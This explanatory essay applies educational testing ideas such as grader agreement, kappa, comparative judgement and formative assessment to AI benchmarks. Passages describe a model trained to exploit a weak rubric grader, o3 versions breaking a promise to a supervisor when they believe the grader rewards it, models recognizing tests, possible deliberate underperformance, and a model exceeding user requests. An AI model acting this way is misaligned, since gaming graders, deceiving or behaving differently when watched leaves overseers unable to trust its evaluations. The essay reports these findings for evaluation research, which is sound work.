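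Training was uneven too. Trainers had reportedly told many writing teachers that scoring within one point of another grader was close enough. But two people choosing scores from 1 to 4 at random would be within a point of each other 62.5% of the time.

Koretz and colleagues could not tell how much each cause contributed. But graders agreed much more on the standardized writing test, which also had five criteria, so the number of criteria was probably not the main cause of disagreement in writing.

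### Training, double marking and adjustment

The next year, Vermont used fewer graders and trained them more. They did all the official scoring at one site over five days. Twice a day they calibrated by scoring pieces that already had agreed scores and discussing any differences. *The Reliability of Vermont Portfolio Scores in the 1992-93 School Year* (Koretz, Klein and colleagues, 1993) compared the two years using each portfolio's total score, which is more reliable than a score on one criterion because some of the errors cancel out.

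| Agreement on total scores | 1992 | 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, grade 4 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Mathematics, grade 8 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| Writing, grade 4 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Writing, grade 8 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Agreement between graders improved considerably in mathematics but hardly at all in writing. The subjects differed less on individual pieces than on total scores. In 1993, agreement on a single criterion for one piece averaged 0.46 and 0.50 in the two grade levels in mathematics, and 0.40 and 0.45 for the best piece of writing. A mathematics total combined at least 35 such scores, compared with only ten for writing.

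Another common remedy is double marking, in which two people grade the same work and the student receives the average. If the graders' errors are independent, adding graders raises reliability just as adding tasks does. Starting from a reliability of 0.43, the best of Vermont's first-year averages, two graders would raise it to 0.60, and six would be needed to pass 0.80.

Examiners can also adjust scores for a grader's severity. Suppose one grader's essays average 5.1 points and everyone else's average 5.9. If the essays were assigned at random and she graded enough of them, the difference probably reflects her severity, and adding 0.8 to her scores would correct it. If the essays weren't assigned at random, she may have received weaker ones. The adjustment can't help when graders disagree about which essays are better, because adding the same amount to all of a grader's scores doesn't change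 how she ranks the essays.

Even perfect grading would not have made portfolio scores comparable across Vermont's schools. Koretz, Stecher and colleagues (1994) found in *The Evolution of a Portfolio Program* that teachers differed in how much they let students revise their work and how much help they allowed from parents and others, so two graders could agree completely about an essay that a parent had largely rewritten.

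### Comparing work in pairs

In comparative judgement, a grader looks at two pieces of work and decides which is better overall, without a scale or rubric. A statistical model then turns many such decisions by different graders into a score for each piece. *A Collaboratively-Derived Research Agenda for E-assessment in Undergraduate Mathematics* explains that the method appeals to mathematics educators because it suits important but nebulous qualities, such as conceptual understanding.

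The usual model is the Bradley–Terry model. If pieces A and B have scores $a$ and $b$, the chance that a grader prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^a}{e^a+e^b} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-b)}}.$$

This is the Rasch model with a second piece of work in place of the test question. If graders prefer A to B three times out of four, the odds are 3 to 1 and the scores differ by $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$. If they also prefer B to C three times out of four, the model predicts odds of 9 to 1 for A over C, or a 90% chance, even if nobody has compared those two.

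Severity no longer matters, because a severe grader is severe with both pieces. But the method requires many comparisons. In *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025) analysed 101 sets of comparisons and concluded that ten per piece are generally enough. For 30 essays, that means 150 comparisons, since each involves two essays. They also recommend that researchers who use the method's standard reliability statistic to judge agreement between graders require at least 0.8, not the customary 0.7.

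AI developers use a very similar method in "arenas", where people enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The best-known arena, LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), also fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes. But voters choose their own prompts, so the models do not all face the same tasks, unlike pupils who have all written the same essay. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model's rank can shift depending on which other models and prompts people enter.

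Votes can also reflect things other than quality. *SciArena* (2025), an arena for questions about scientific literature, mentions answer length and formatting. These biases depend partly on how the vote works. *SocialArena* (2026) compares models at role-play, gives its graders detailed criteria and makes them justify every choice. The longer answer won only 51% of the time, but role-play answers tend to be short, so length had less chance to sway the graders. They did slightly favour the second answer, choosing it in 44% of comparisons and the first in 39%.

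A developer can also benefit from choosing which result to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Even identical models get slightly different scores by chance, so the highest of several is likely to be too high. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. On the arena's scale, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of contests against the lower-scoring model.

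### When agreement is luck

Reports on grading often give the percentage of cases in which two graders agreed. This can be misleading because graders can agree by chance. Suppose two graders each pass 80% of answers at random, without reading them. They both pass $0.8 \times 0.8 = 64\%$ of the answers and both fail $0.2 \times 0.2 = 4\%$, so they agree on 68%.

In 1960, the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction called kappa. It has the same form as Scott's $\pi$, which Chandak and colleagues used to compare scoring methods, but allows for graders with different pass rates:

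$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is how often the graders agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by luck. The random graders have a kappa of 0. If two graders with the same pass rates agreed on 84% of answers, their kappa would be $(0.84-0.68)/(1-0.68) = 0.5$.

In Vermont, two graders gave 89% of students the same score on one grade 8 mathematics criterion. But one of them had given 92% of students the lowest possible score, and with scores so concentrated, chance alone would produce 85% agreement. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore only about 0.27. That doesn't prove the graders were careless, because when nearly all the work gets the same score, graders have few chances to show that they can tell good work from bad.

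### How well do model graders agree with people?

Expert graders are slow and expensive. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues report that each comparison took an expert more than an hour on average. They also trained a model grader, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time, compared with 71% agreement among the experts themselves.

It's tempting to treat 71% as the most any grader could achieve, but it isn't. Suppose one piece of work in each pair really is better, and each expert independently identifies it 82.4% of the time. Two experts will then agree

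$$0.824^2 + 0.176^2 = 71\%$$

of the time, while a perfect grader would agree with each of them 82.4% of the time. On the same assumptions, a grader that agrees with the experts 66% of the time is right about 75% of the time, so it is further behind them than the five-point difference suggests. But professionals may also disagree because they value different things, and then there may be no right answer for a grader to find.

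*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), the largest comparison of model graders, tested 21 graders on three benchmarks. On MT-Bench, where people chose the better of two answers, the graders made the same choice 79% to 85% of the time. Agreement was much lower after correcting for chance, with kappas from 0.38 to 0.51.

Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to chance agreement, but chance can't explain all of it. If a grader agrees with people 85% of the time and chance agreement is one third, as they assume, kappa is

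$$\frac{0.85-0.33}{1-0.33} \approx 0.78,$$

not the 0.48 they give. Their percentages leave out comparisons that people called a tie, and kappa apparently includes them. The graders may therefore be fairly good at choosing a winner when people see one, but poor at recognizing a tie.

A grader that does well on one kind of work may do badly on another. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench but the second-lowest on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest kappa on JudgeBench, at 0.88. A company that wants a model to grade mathematics should therefore test how well it grades mathematics, even if it already grades chat responses well.

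### Consistent graders can be biased

Norman and colleagues also had 16 of the models grade the same pairs several times, with the two answers in both orders. Qwen 3 8B was almost perfectly consistent from one run to the next (0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect). But the first answer's share of wins was 19 percentage points away from the 50% an even-handed grader would give it. Consistency alone doesn't make a grader useful, since a program that always chose the first answer would be perfectly consistent.

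Position bias can be small, and for Claude Opus 4.6 it was less than half a percentage point. Evaluators can also cancel much of the bias by showing the grader every pair in both orders and averaging the results.

Graders can appear more consistent than they are. When Anand had models grade the same answers repeatedly, 99.8% of the repeats were at first identical because the service that ran the models had saved the first response and was returning copies of it.

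Some reliability statistics reflect the answers more than the grader. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against lists of ten claims. Zhu had constructed the answers and knew which claims each one contained. KR-20, a traditional statistic that measures how well the items on a test agree with one another, was 0.522 for the model's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones, so a perfect grader would have appeared no more reliable by this measure.

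The reason is clearest in a simplified version of the statistic. For $K$ items with an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, it is

$$\frac{K\bar\rho}{1+(K-1)\bar\rho} = \frac{10 \times 0.098}{1+9 \times 0.098} = 0.52.$$

The correlation of 0.098 comes from the correct verdicts, so it depends only on which claims tend to appear together in the answers. In simulations with the model's error rate held fixed, changing how much the answers differed in quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68.

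Comparing the grader's verdicts with the correct ones was much more informative. The grader marked 10.4% of missing claims as present, but only 0.1% of present claims as missing. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of its 85 errors. An evaluator who knew this could rewrite those five items and would expect the grader to be too generous.

### Using several model graders

Model graders can be harder on some models than on others, which can distort a ranking in a way that equal severity would not. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models answer MT-Bench's questions and grade all five sets of answers, including their own, on a ten-point scale. GPT-5.2's average grades ranged from 6.1 for Qwen 2.5 7B to 8.7 for its own answers. Qwen gave all five models averages between 7.9 and 8.0 and placed itself in a tie for first, although the panel as a whole ranked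 it last.

Having all five graders grade every answer is expensive. Zhu and colleagues instead rotate them, so each grades an equal share of every model's answers. A grader that marks one model unusually harshly then lowers that model's score no more than it would if all five graded everything. The table shows how often each method, with five grades per question, ranked a different model first than the full panel did.

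| Method | Different model in first place |
|---|---|
| One grader for everything | 51% |
| A random grader for each answer | 33% |
| All five graders for one answer per question | 27% |
| Five graders in rotation | 20% |

Rotation did better than using all five graders on each answer because it covered five answers per question for the same number of grades. However, it only reproduces the panel's opinion, so if all five graders overrate confident answers, the average grade for those answers will also be too high.

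Grading instructions can matter as much as the number of graders. As with the observers in the revolver example, extra questions can't make up for disagreement between graders, so there is a limit to how dependably a single grader can rank models. Anand estimated this limit as a generalizability coefficient. On MT-Bench, it was 0.62 with a generic five-point rubric and 0.80 with the benchmark's own instructions, which include a ten-point scale and reference answers for some questions. With those instructions, the number of graders needed to reach 0.80 on 30 questions fell from 18 to three.

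Asking graders to choose between two answers raised the limit to 0.99, though that estimate comes from only 11 systems. It also introduced position bias, as a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. The median improvement in 53 published comparisons of this kind was 7.0 points, so a researcher who always put the new system's answer first could report a typical improvement where there was none.

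### Reliable scores and worse answers

In the same study, Anand compared model graders with people who had rated computer-written summaries. The models disagreed less than human experts did about which systems were better, and far less than crowdworkers did. But increasing the model graders from one to nine and the articles from 10 to 50 raised the reliability coefficient from 0.71 to 0.96, while the correlation with the experts' ranking rose only from 0.60 to 0.71. Much of the extra reliability was agreement among the models. The study covered one aspect of quality on an old summarization task, so the exact figures may not apply to other work.

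Errors that all graders share become more serious when developers use the grades to train a model. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model to answer medical and science questions by rewarding it for meeting the criteria in a rubric. A panel of three stronger models checked the training grader's decisions.

When GPT-4o-mini, a weak grader, scored the answers, the model learned to exploit the grader's mistakes. In medicine, the share of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% early in training to 65% by the end. Often the rubric required two things and the grader gave credit when the answer met only one. With a stronger grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

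But the stronger grader didn't solve the problem, because the rubric was incomplete. After training on the medical questions, panel members preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness had risen by about one point, while factual correctness had fallen by 0.9 and conciseness by 2.9.

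About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should include, such as a particular fact or a warning. Listing every way an answer could be wrong or long-winded is much harder. A model could therefore raise its score by adding material, much as students could learn an essay formula that graders like. The panel members were also models and might share a dislike of long answers that doctors wouldn't have. Still, the same panel reached opposite verdicts with and without the rubric, so a high rubric score was not enough to show that the answers had improved.

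*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a way to detect during training whether a model is learning to suit its particular grader. It works like an audit test, with a second, stronger grader from a different model family regularly scoring the same answers. The gap between the two scores grows if the model is learning to suit the training grader, but stays constant if that grader always scores a little too high.

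### Learning to please the grader

A student may write what a teacher wants to hear without believing it, and the teacher may not be able to tell from the essay alone. Similarly, a model that does what its developers want and one that does whatever it expects the grader to reward will behave identically as long as the two coincide. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell these models apart.

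Researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained each copy further on a different set of invented documents. One set said that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other said the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

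| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader believed to reward completion | Broke the promise: grader believed to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader would reward. The researchers used documents to tell the model about the grader because doing so in the prompt might have made it suspect a test. They found a similar trend in coding style, a less serious matter. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions increasingly followed the style they believed the grader preferred over the one they believed users or developers wanted.

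The results don't show how often the public version of o3 would break a promise, because that version had further training. The early version also broke fewer promises after reading either set of documents than it had before, probably because both sets discussed honesty so much. The difference between the two copies is therefore better evidence than either percentage alone, and it grew from 16 points early in training to 78 late in training.

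## How far do test conditions decide the result?

Lee Cronbach, who helped develop generalizability theory, also pointed out that testers may want to measure either maximum performance, which is what people can do when they try their hardest, or typical performance, which is what they usually do. For example, a learner who parks perfectly during a driving test may usually park badly.

In 1988, Paul Sackett and colleagues compared how fast supermarket cashiers worked on ordinary days, as recorded by their tills, with how fast they processed a set load of groceries when asked to do their best. The two speeds correlated only weakly, so a manager who promoted the fastest cashiers in the timed trial would have picked many who were not among the fastest on ordinary days.

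Most AI capability scores are closer to maximum than typical performance, because developers choose favourable settings and the tasks are clearly stated. That suits a safety team that wants to know whether a model could help someone break into a power grid. A company deciding whether a model can handle a week of vague requests from its staff needs to know its typical performance. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a wide gap between the two in OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted. Typical performance also depends on the user, as the trial of medical chatbots showed.

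A success is better evidence of a model's maximum performance than a failure is. If a model solves a new problem, it can usually solve problems of that kind. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or it may have run out of time, lost track of its earlier work or misread the required format. A failure is evidence of inability only if the model had a fair chance to succeed.

### Effort

Students have little reason to try hard on a test that doesn't count. Uri Gneezy and colleagues (2019) measured how much this affects scores in high schools in Shanghai and the United States. Students had 25 minutes to answer 25 mathematics questions from PISA, the international survey that ranks countries by the skills of their 15-year-olds. Just before the test, the researchers gave some American students $25 and said they would take back a dollar for each wrong or unanswered question. Some students in Shanghai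 got a similar offer. Nobody had time to prepare, so any improvement had to come from effort during the test.

The money made no detectable difference in Shanghai, presumably because students there were already trying hard. In the United States, students with money at stake attempted more questions and got more of them right, which raised their scores by roughly 0.2 standard deviations. Gneezy and colleagues estimated that the same extra effort would have moved the United States from 36th to 19th in PISA's 2012 mathematics ranking. That assumes students in every other country would have done no better with money at stake, which is unlikely. Still, the unpaid test understated what the American students could do and exaggerated Shanghai's lead.

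A model doesn't get bored when nothing is at stake, but evaluators decide how much work it can do. Many models have a setting for how long they reason. Evaluators also limit how much text a model may write and how many attempts it gets. If a model has a chance $p$ of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt will succeed at least once in 50 attempts 92% of the time. The 92% figure is relevant only if the user can recognize a successful attempt. A hacker can see which attack worked, but a patient given 50 different diagnoses usually can't tell which one is right. Bradley Brown and colleagues (2024) raised an older model's score on a set of software bugs from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. They could use the projects' own tests to identify the repairs that worked.

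Steven Wise and Xiaojing Kong (2005) used response times to identify students who weren't trying on computer-based school tests, since an answer that arrives faster than anyone could read the question is almost certainly a guess. An evaluator can similarly check the records of failed runs for crashes and exhausted budgets, and exclude those runs to get a better estimate of maximum performance. But if the model itself keeps wasting its budget, users will have the same trouble, so those failures belong in an estimate of typical performance.

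### Removing an obstacle or supplying the ability

Schools often change test conditions for students with disabilities, for example by giving them extra time or having someone read the questions aloud. These changes, called accommodations, should remove an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested. Reading a mathematics problem aloud to a blind student does this. If someone reads the passage aloud in a reading test, however, the student no longer has to do the reading that the test is meant to measure.

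One way to tell the difference is to give the same help to students who shouldn't need it. If they don't improve and students with disabilities do, the help probably removed an obstacle. Stephen Sireci and colleagues (2005) reviewed 28 studies of accommodations and found that extra time tended to help all students, but helped students with disabilities more. The time limits apparently held back many students. In that case, it would be fairer to relax the limit for everyone, unless speed is part of what the test should measure.

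The same question applies to the tools a model is given. A calculator removes an obstacle if the construct is planning an experiment, but supplies the ability being measured if the construct is arithmetic. A scaffold can supply far more than a calculator. The Decoder, a news site, reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-crafted scaffold scored 97.1% on a known game but 0% on an unfamiliar one. Two games are a tiny sample, but comparing known and unfamiliar tasks is a good check for any scaffold. Help that removes an obstacle should still work on a new task, whereas a strategy that an engineer wrote for one game probably won't.

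Testing people without the tools they normally use can make the result a weaker guide to how they will perform. In *When the Target Domain Changes*, Gui (2026) discusses English tests for university admission, which test-takers complete without AI, although students increasingly read and write with its help. Gui argues that an unaided score is still evidence of basic English, but weaker evidence of how well someone will cope at a university where people work this way. Gui proposes, so far only in theory, giving all test-takers the same AI assistant, recording how they use it, and letting it help them understand a text but not write their answers. Similarly, if a coding model will have a terminal and a search engine at work, testing it without them may reveal something about the model but leaves out much of what the employer wants to know.

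### Counting the hints

Dynamic assessment makes help part of the measurement. The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky described two ten-year-olds who would have scored the same on an ordinary test, since both could solve problems typical of eight-year-olds when working alone. With an adult's guidance, one could solve problems meant for twelve-year-olds, while the other could manage only those for nine-year-olds.

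In the 1980s, Joseph Campione and Ann Brown turned this idea into a scoring method. When a child got stuck on a puzzle, the tester offered hints in a fixed order, from a vague nudge to a full explanation, and counted how many the child needed. The counts helped predict how much children would later learn, even after accounting for their unaided scores.

An evaluator can likewise give hints when a model fails. The first hint might clarify the required output, and later ones might suggest a tool or give a worked example, like those that helped one model with questions about mental states. Suppose two coding models each solve 40% of a set of tasks, and a reminder to run the project's tests raises the first to 75% and the second to 42%. The first model was failing mostly because it skipped this step, which a company can fix by adding a sentence to its prompt. The second has some other problem.

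Help can also make scores harder to compare. Erin Caffrey, Douglas Fuchs and Lynn Fuchs (2008) reviewed 24 studies of dynamic assessment and found that it predicted later achievement better when testers gave standard feedback than when they adapted the feedback to each child's answers. One possible reason is that a score based on tailored help partly reflects the tester's skill. Similarly, if an engineer spends a week refining the prompts for one model and an afternoon on those for another, the difference between the models' scores partly reflects the engineer's work.

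### ARC-AGI-3: one model, two scores

In each ARC-AGI-3 game, the model gets a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a list of permitted actions. It must work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score compares the number of actions it needs on each level with a human baseline, which is the median number that people who completed the level needed on their first try. A model gets 100% only if it completes every level in no more actions than the baseline. Few people would score 100%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

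The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tests models in two scaffolds, or "harnesses". The standard harness is the same for every company's models, and the model has to decide what to keep in its notes as it plays. The "provider adapter" uses the model developer's own memory features, which preserve the model's private reasoning between requests and condense long histories. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% with the standard harness.

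ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a more detailed comparison for the model's predecessor, which came out in September 2026:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Changing the effort setting changed the score by up to 45 points with the standard harness, but by only about three with the adapter. An evaluator who had tried only the standard harness at low effort would have reported 17.5% for a model that could score 99.9%. The adapter runs were cheaper at every setting, so a bigger budget does not explain their advantage. At maximum effort, they cost about $17,000, compared with $26,000 for the standard harness.

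GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% is strong evidence about maximum performance. It shows the model can work out unfamiliar games of this kind and play them efficiently when it keeps its earlier reasoning. It is much weaker evidence about work outside the games, which have fixed rules and definite goals. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticizes OpenAI for announcing the era of artificial general intelligence based on the earlier model's 99.9%. ARC Prize called that result a major milestone but did not claim the model was generally intelligent.

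The 70.3% shows how efficiently GPT-6.2 Astra plays when it has to manage its memory through notes. The adapter result shows that the model can work out all of the games, so the 70.3% shouldn't be read as the share it can solve. The standard score is useful for comparing models under the same conditions. On the standard harness, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8%. With an adapter, Gemini scored 97.5%, which reduced its gap to GPT-6.2 Astra from about 20 points to 2.5.

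Whether the adapter removes an obstacle or supplies an ability depends on the construct. The human testers had no scratch pad, but they could remember what they had been thinking a move earlier. The adapter gives the model a similar kind of memory and contains no information about the games, so it looks like a fair accommodation for a test of learning unfamiliar rules. If the construct includes deciding what is worth writing down, though, the adapter supplies part of the ability being tested.

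Code tools depart more clearly from the conditions the human testers had. In another scaffold, PRO-LONG, GPT-6 Astra could write and run its own programs. For one maze game, it wrote a route finder, then added programs to handle combat and predict patrol movements. The human testers had no such tools, and ARC Prize treats the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

Selective retries are harder to defend as a way to compare models. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe a scaffold that makes a model write each game's rules as a program and test them. They reran every game on which the first model scored below 80, using a different model or setting, and kept the higher score. Such a rule can raise an average even if the second run is no better than the first. Suppose a model is equally likely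 to score 60 or 100 on any game, so its average is 80. If it replays every game on which it scored 60 and keeps the better result, its expected average rises to

$$0.5\times100 + 0.5\times(0.5\times60+0.5\times100) = 90.$$

### When a model recognizes the test

Conditions that help measure maximum performance may be bad for observing typical performance, because they make it obvious that someone is running a test. Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given one transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the evaluation as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% by chance.

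A model that has been told to look for tests may notice more of them. Without such prompting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility that it was being tested in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit (Anthropic, 2025). A model might also suspect a test without mentioning it, so the researchers suppressed internal activity associated with such suspicions. The model then misbehaved more often in some tests. These results are more than a year old, and newer models may well be better at recognizing tests.

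Recognizing a test does little to undermine a high mathematics score, since knowing that a problem comes from an exam doesn't solve it. Recognition matters much more when a test measures habits, such as whether a model asks before deleting a file or admits that it skipped a step. If a model asks permission in 95% of tests but suspects in most of them that it is being tested, the 95% may not apply to ordinary work. A model could also underperform deliberately, and its score would then underestimate its ability even under generous conditions.

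Mowshowitz quotes results from the research firm SemiAnalysis in which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 37.6% for alignment on a benchmark called GDPx, four times the previous best. Much of the gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks, where the model asked for permission before acting. But Mowshowitz also says that it commonly goes beyond what users asked for. The difference in tasks could easily explain this contrast, and these reports don't show whether the model recognized the benchmark as a test. Checking a sample of its real work would show whether it asks for permission there too.

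### The same conditions for every model?

One argument for standard conditions is that they make scores comparable. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 with the official harness. Two months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with the adapter and 62.7% with the standard harness. Comparing 7.8% with 99.9% would credit the new model with the adapter's effect as well as its own improvement, which was large even with the standard harness. Standard conditions also prevent the ingenuity of the engineers who build scaffolds from affecting scores, which is why ARC Prize chose a simple harness.

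The same test conditions can suit some models better than others. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, although OpenAI had trained the model to rely on it. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarizing the history raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but it uses the same two settings in ChatGPT and its coding product, so the higher score better represents what its customers get.

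Tuning has no natural stopping point. A developer can spend months adjusting prompts and tools for its own model, then run a competitor's model with the default settings. A compromise would be to give each developer the same practice games, budget and number of days to prepare a scaffold. Evaluators would then run each scaffold once on games that nobody had seen. A hand-crafted strategy like the one that raised Claude Opus 4.6's score to 97.1% would help little on those games, but general improvements to a model's memory would still help.

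Readers need to know the test conditions, whichever approach evaluators choose. Besides the settings, tools and limits, Carro and colleagues recommend specifying how the evaluator accessed the model and, where relevant, the computing hardware. ARC Prize now publishes and labels scores from both harnesses, so readers can choose the one that suits their purpose.

That choice matters most when someone wants to conclude that a model *cannot* do something. Suppose a developer says its model is safe to release because the model failed every task in a hacking test. Attackers will go beyond the standard harness by trying different prompts, adding tools and rerunning failed attempts, so the developer needs to have tried at least as hard.

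## Can one evaluation both guide training and certify ability?

A developer whose model fails a third of its coding tasks can publish the score, or find out what went wrong and train the model to do better. The philosopher Michael Scriven called these two uses summative and formative evaluation in 1967, when writing about how to evaluate educational programmes. Two years later, the psychologist Benjamin Bloom applied the distinction to students.

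Educators have since disagreed about what counts as formative. *The past, present and future of educational assessment* (2022) explains that the term originally referred to timing, so a test could be formative if it came early enough to change the outcome. After 1989, many educators reserved the term for informal questions and feedback in class, while test publishers sold banks of questions as "formative assessments". Bennett (2011), in *Formative assessment*, considers both views too simple, because a good test won't help if the teacher responds badly to the results, and a good classroom routine can't make up for uninformative questions.

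In 1989, the researcher Royce Sadler gave the most influential account of how formative assessment works. Students need to know the standard they are aiming for, compare their own work with it, and act to close the gap. Suppose a student adds 1/2 and 1/3 and gets 2/5. This suggests she adds the tops and bottoms of fractions separately. Her teacher can point out that 2/5 is less than the 1/2 she started with, show her how to use a common denominator, and then give her two new fractions to add to see whether she has understood.

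If the teacher had written only "7 out of 10" on her work, the student would have known there was a gap but not how to close it. Sadler called information that nobody can act on "dangling data" and gave a summary grade as an example.

### How much does formative assessment help?

Black and Wiliam (1998), in *Assessment and Classroom Learning*, reviewed the research and concluded that more frequent feedback could produce substantial learning gains. In a pamphlet the same year, they put the effect of formative assessment at 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. Bennett estimates that this is roughly double what American children in the upper primary and lower secondary grades typically gain in a year on standardized tests.

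Advocates often attributed these figures to a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of earlier studies. Bennett points out that the pamphlet gave no source for them, and that the longer review has a section titled "No Meta Analysis". In it, Black and Wiliam explained that at most about 20 studies were rigorous enough to combine, and that these were too different for an average to mean much.

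In a meta-analysis of feedback in workplaces as well as schools, Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi (1996) found an average effect of 0.41, but in 38% of cases people did worse with feedback than without it. Feedback helped much more with simple tasks than complex ones.

Neal Kingston and Brooke Nash (2011) found only 13 studies of formative assessment in schools that met their criteria, with an average effect of about 0.20. A 2015 erratum corrected eight science results that they had mistaken for reading results, which raised the estimate for science from 0.09 to 0.19 but left the overall average at about 0.20. Yao, Amos and colleagues combined 118 studies in a meta-analysis and found an average effect of 0.25. Effects were larger in studies that had not assigned students or classes at random, which suggests that some of the apparent benefit came from other differences between the groups.

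*The Effect of Embedding Formative Assessment on Pupil Attainment* (Anders, Foliano and colleagues, 2022) avoided that problem by randomly choosing half of 140 English secondary schools to receive materials for a two-year programme. Teachers in the programme met every month to discuss formative assessment and watched one another's lessons. Among the 25,393 pupils compared, those in the programme's schools scored 0.09 standard deviations higher in the national examinations at age 16, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

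The 95% interval ran from −0.01 to 0.18, so the trial could not quite rule out no effect, but it suggests that this programme achieved less than the 0.20 average from smaller studies. Excluding schools that already took part in a similar programme raised the estimate to 0.11. *Embedding Formative Assessment*, published by the Education Endowment Foundation, the charity that paid for the trial, describes the main result as two months' additional progress and notes that many schools already prioritised formative assessment. The trial therefore measured the benefit of helping teachers do more of it or do it better, which could be much smaller than the benefit of having it at all.

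Wiliam himself later warned against relying on effect sizes, in a passage quoted by the education blogger Didau. One difficulty is that they depend on who takes part. If a programme adds 5 points to everyone's score and scores have a standard deviation of 10, the effect size is 0.5. In a study of only the top half of the same students, the standard deviation would be about 6, so the same 5 points would give an effect size of 0.83.

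We can't estimate from these results how much feedback would help an AI developer, but Bennett's account of how formative assessment can fail is more useful. The teacher may misdiagnose the student's problem, or diagnose it correctly but follow with teaching that doesn't help. Bennett wants separate evidence for the diagnosis and for the teaching.

### Finding out what a model needs to learn

An average score is dangling data for a developer too. A model that often misreads requests and one that makes mistakes in long programs can get the same score on a set of coding tasks, but they need different training.

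The simplest remedy is error analysis, in which someone reads a sample of failures and sorts them by cause. In his handbook *Machine Learning Yearning* (2018), Andrew Ng gives the example of a program that recognizes cats and is wrong about 10% of pictures. If 5% of its mistakes are dogs that it took for cats, fixing every one would only reduce the error rate to 9.5%, but if half are dogs, the rate could fall to 5%. An afternoon of reading could therefore prevent months of work on a minor cause of error. Error analysis can also show that the test was at fault and not the model, as OpenAI's engineers found when they reviewed failures on SWE-bench Verified.

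Another approach is to break the score down by skill. Mazda Moayeri and colleagues (2025) used models' written explanations to work out which skills each of 46,000 benchmark questions required. Three leading models of the time were within 0.4% of each other in overall accuracy, but compared with the other two, Gemini 1.5 Pro was 18% more accurate at computing molar mass and 19% less accurate at applying constitutional law. Sending each question to the model strongest in the relevant skills raised accuracy by 3%, including on questions the researchers had not used to build the models' skill profiles, so the differences were not just luck.

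In a small benchmark they easily could be. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of success on every question, and an evaluator divides 500 questions into 50 skills with ten questions each. The chance of getting three or fewer right in any one skill is about 5.5%, so the evaluator should expect

$$50 \times 0.055 \approx 2.7$$

skills to look like serious weaknesses when the model has none. A developer who trained the model on these skills would probably see its scores on them rise at the next test anyway, because the bad luck would be unlikely to recur.

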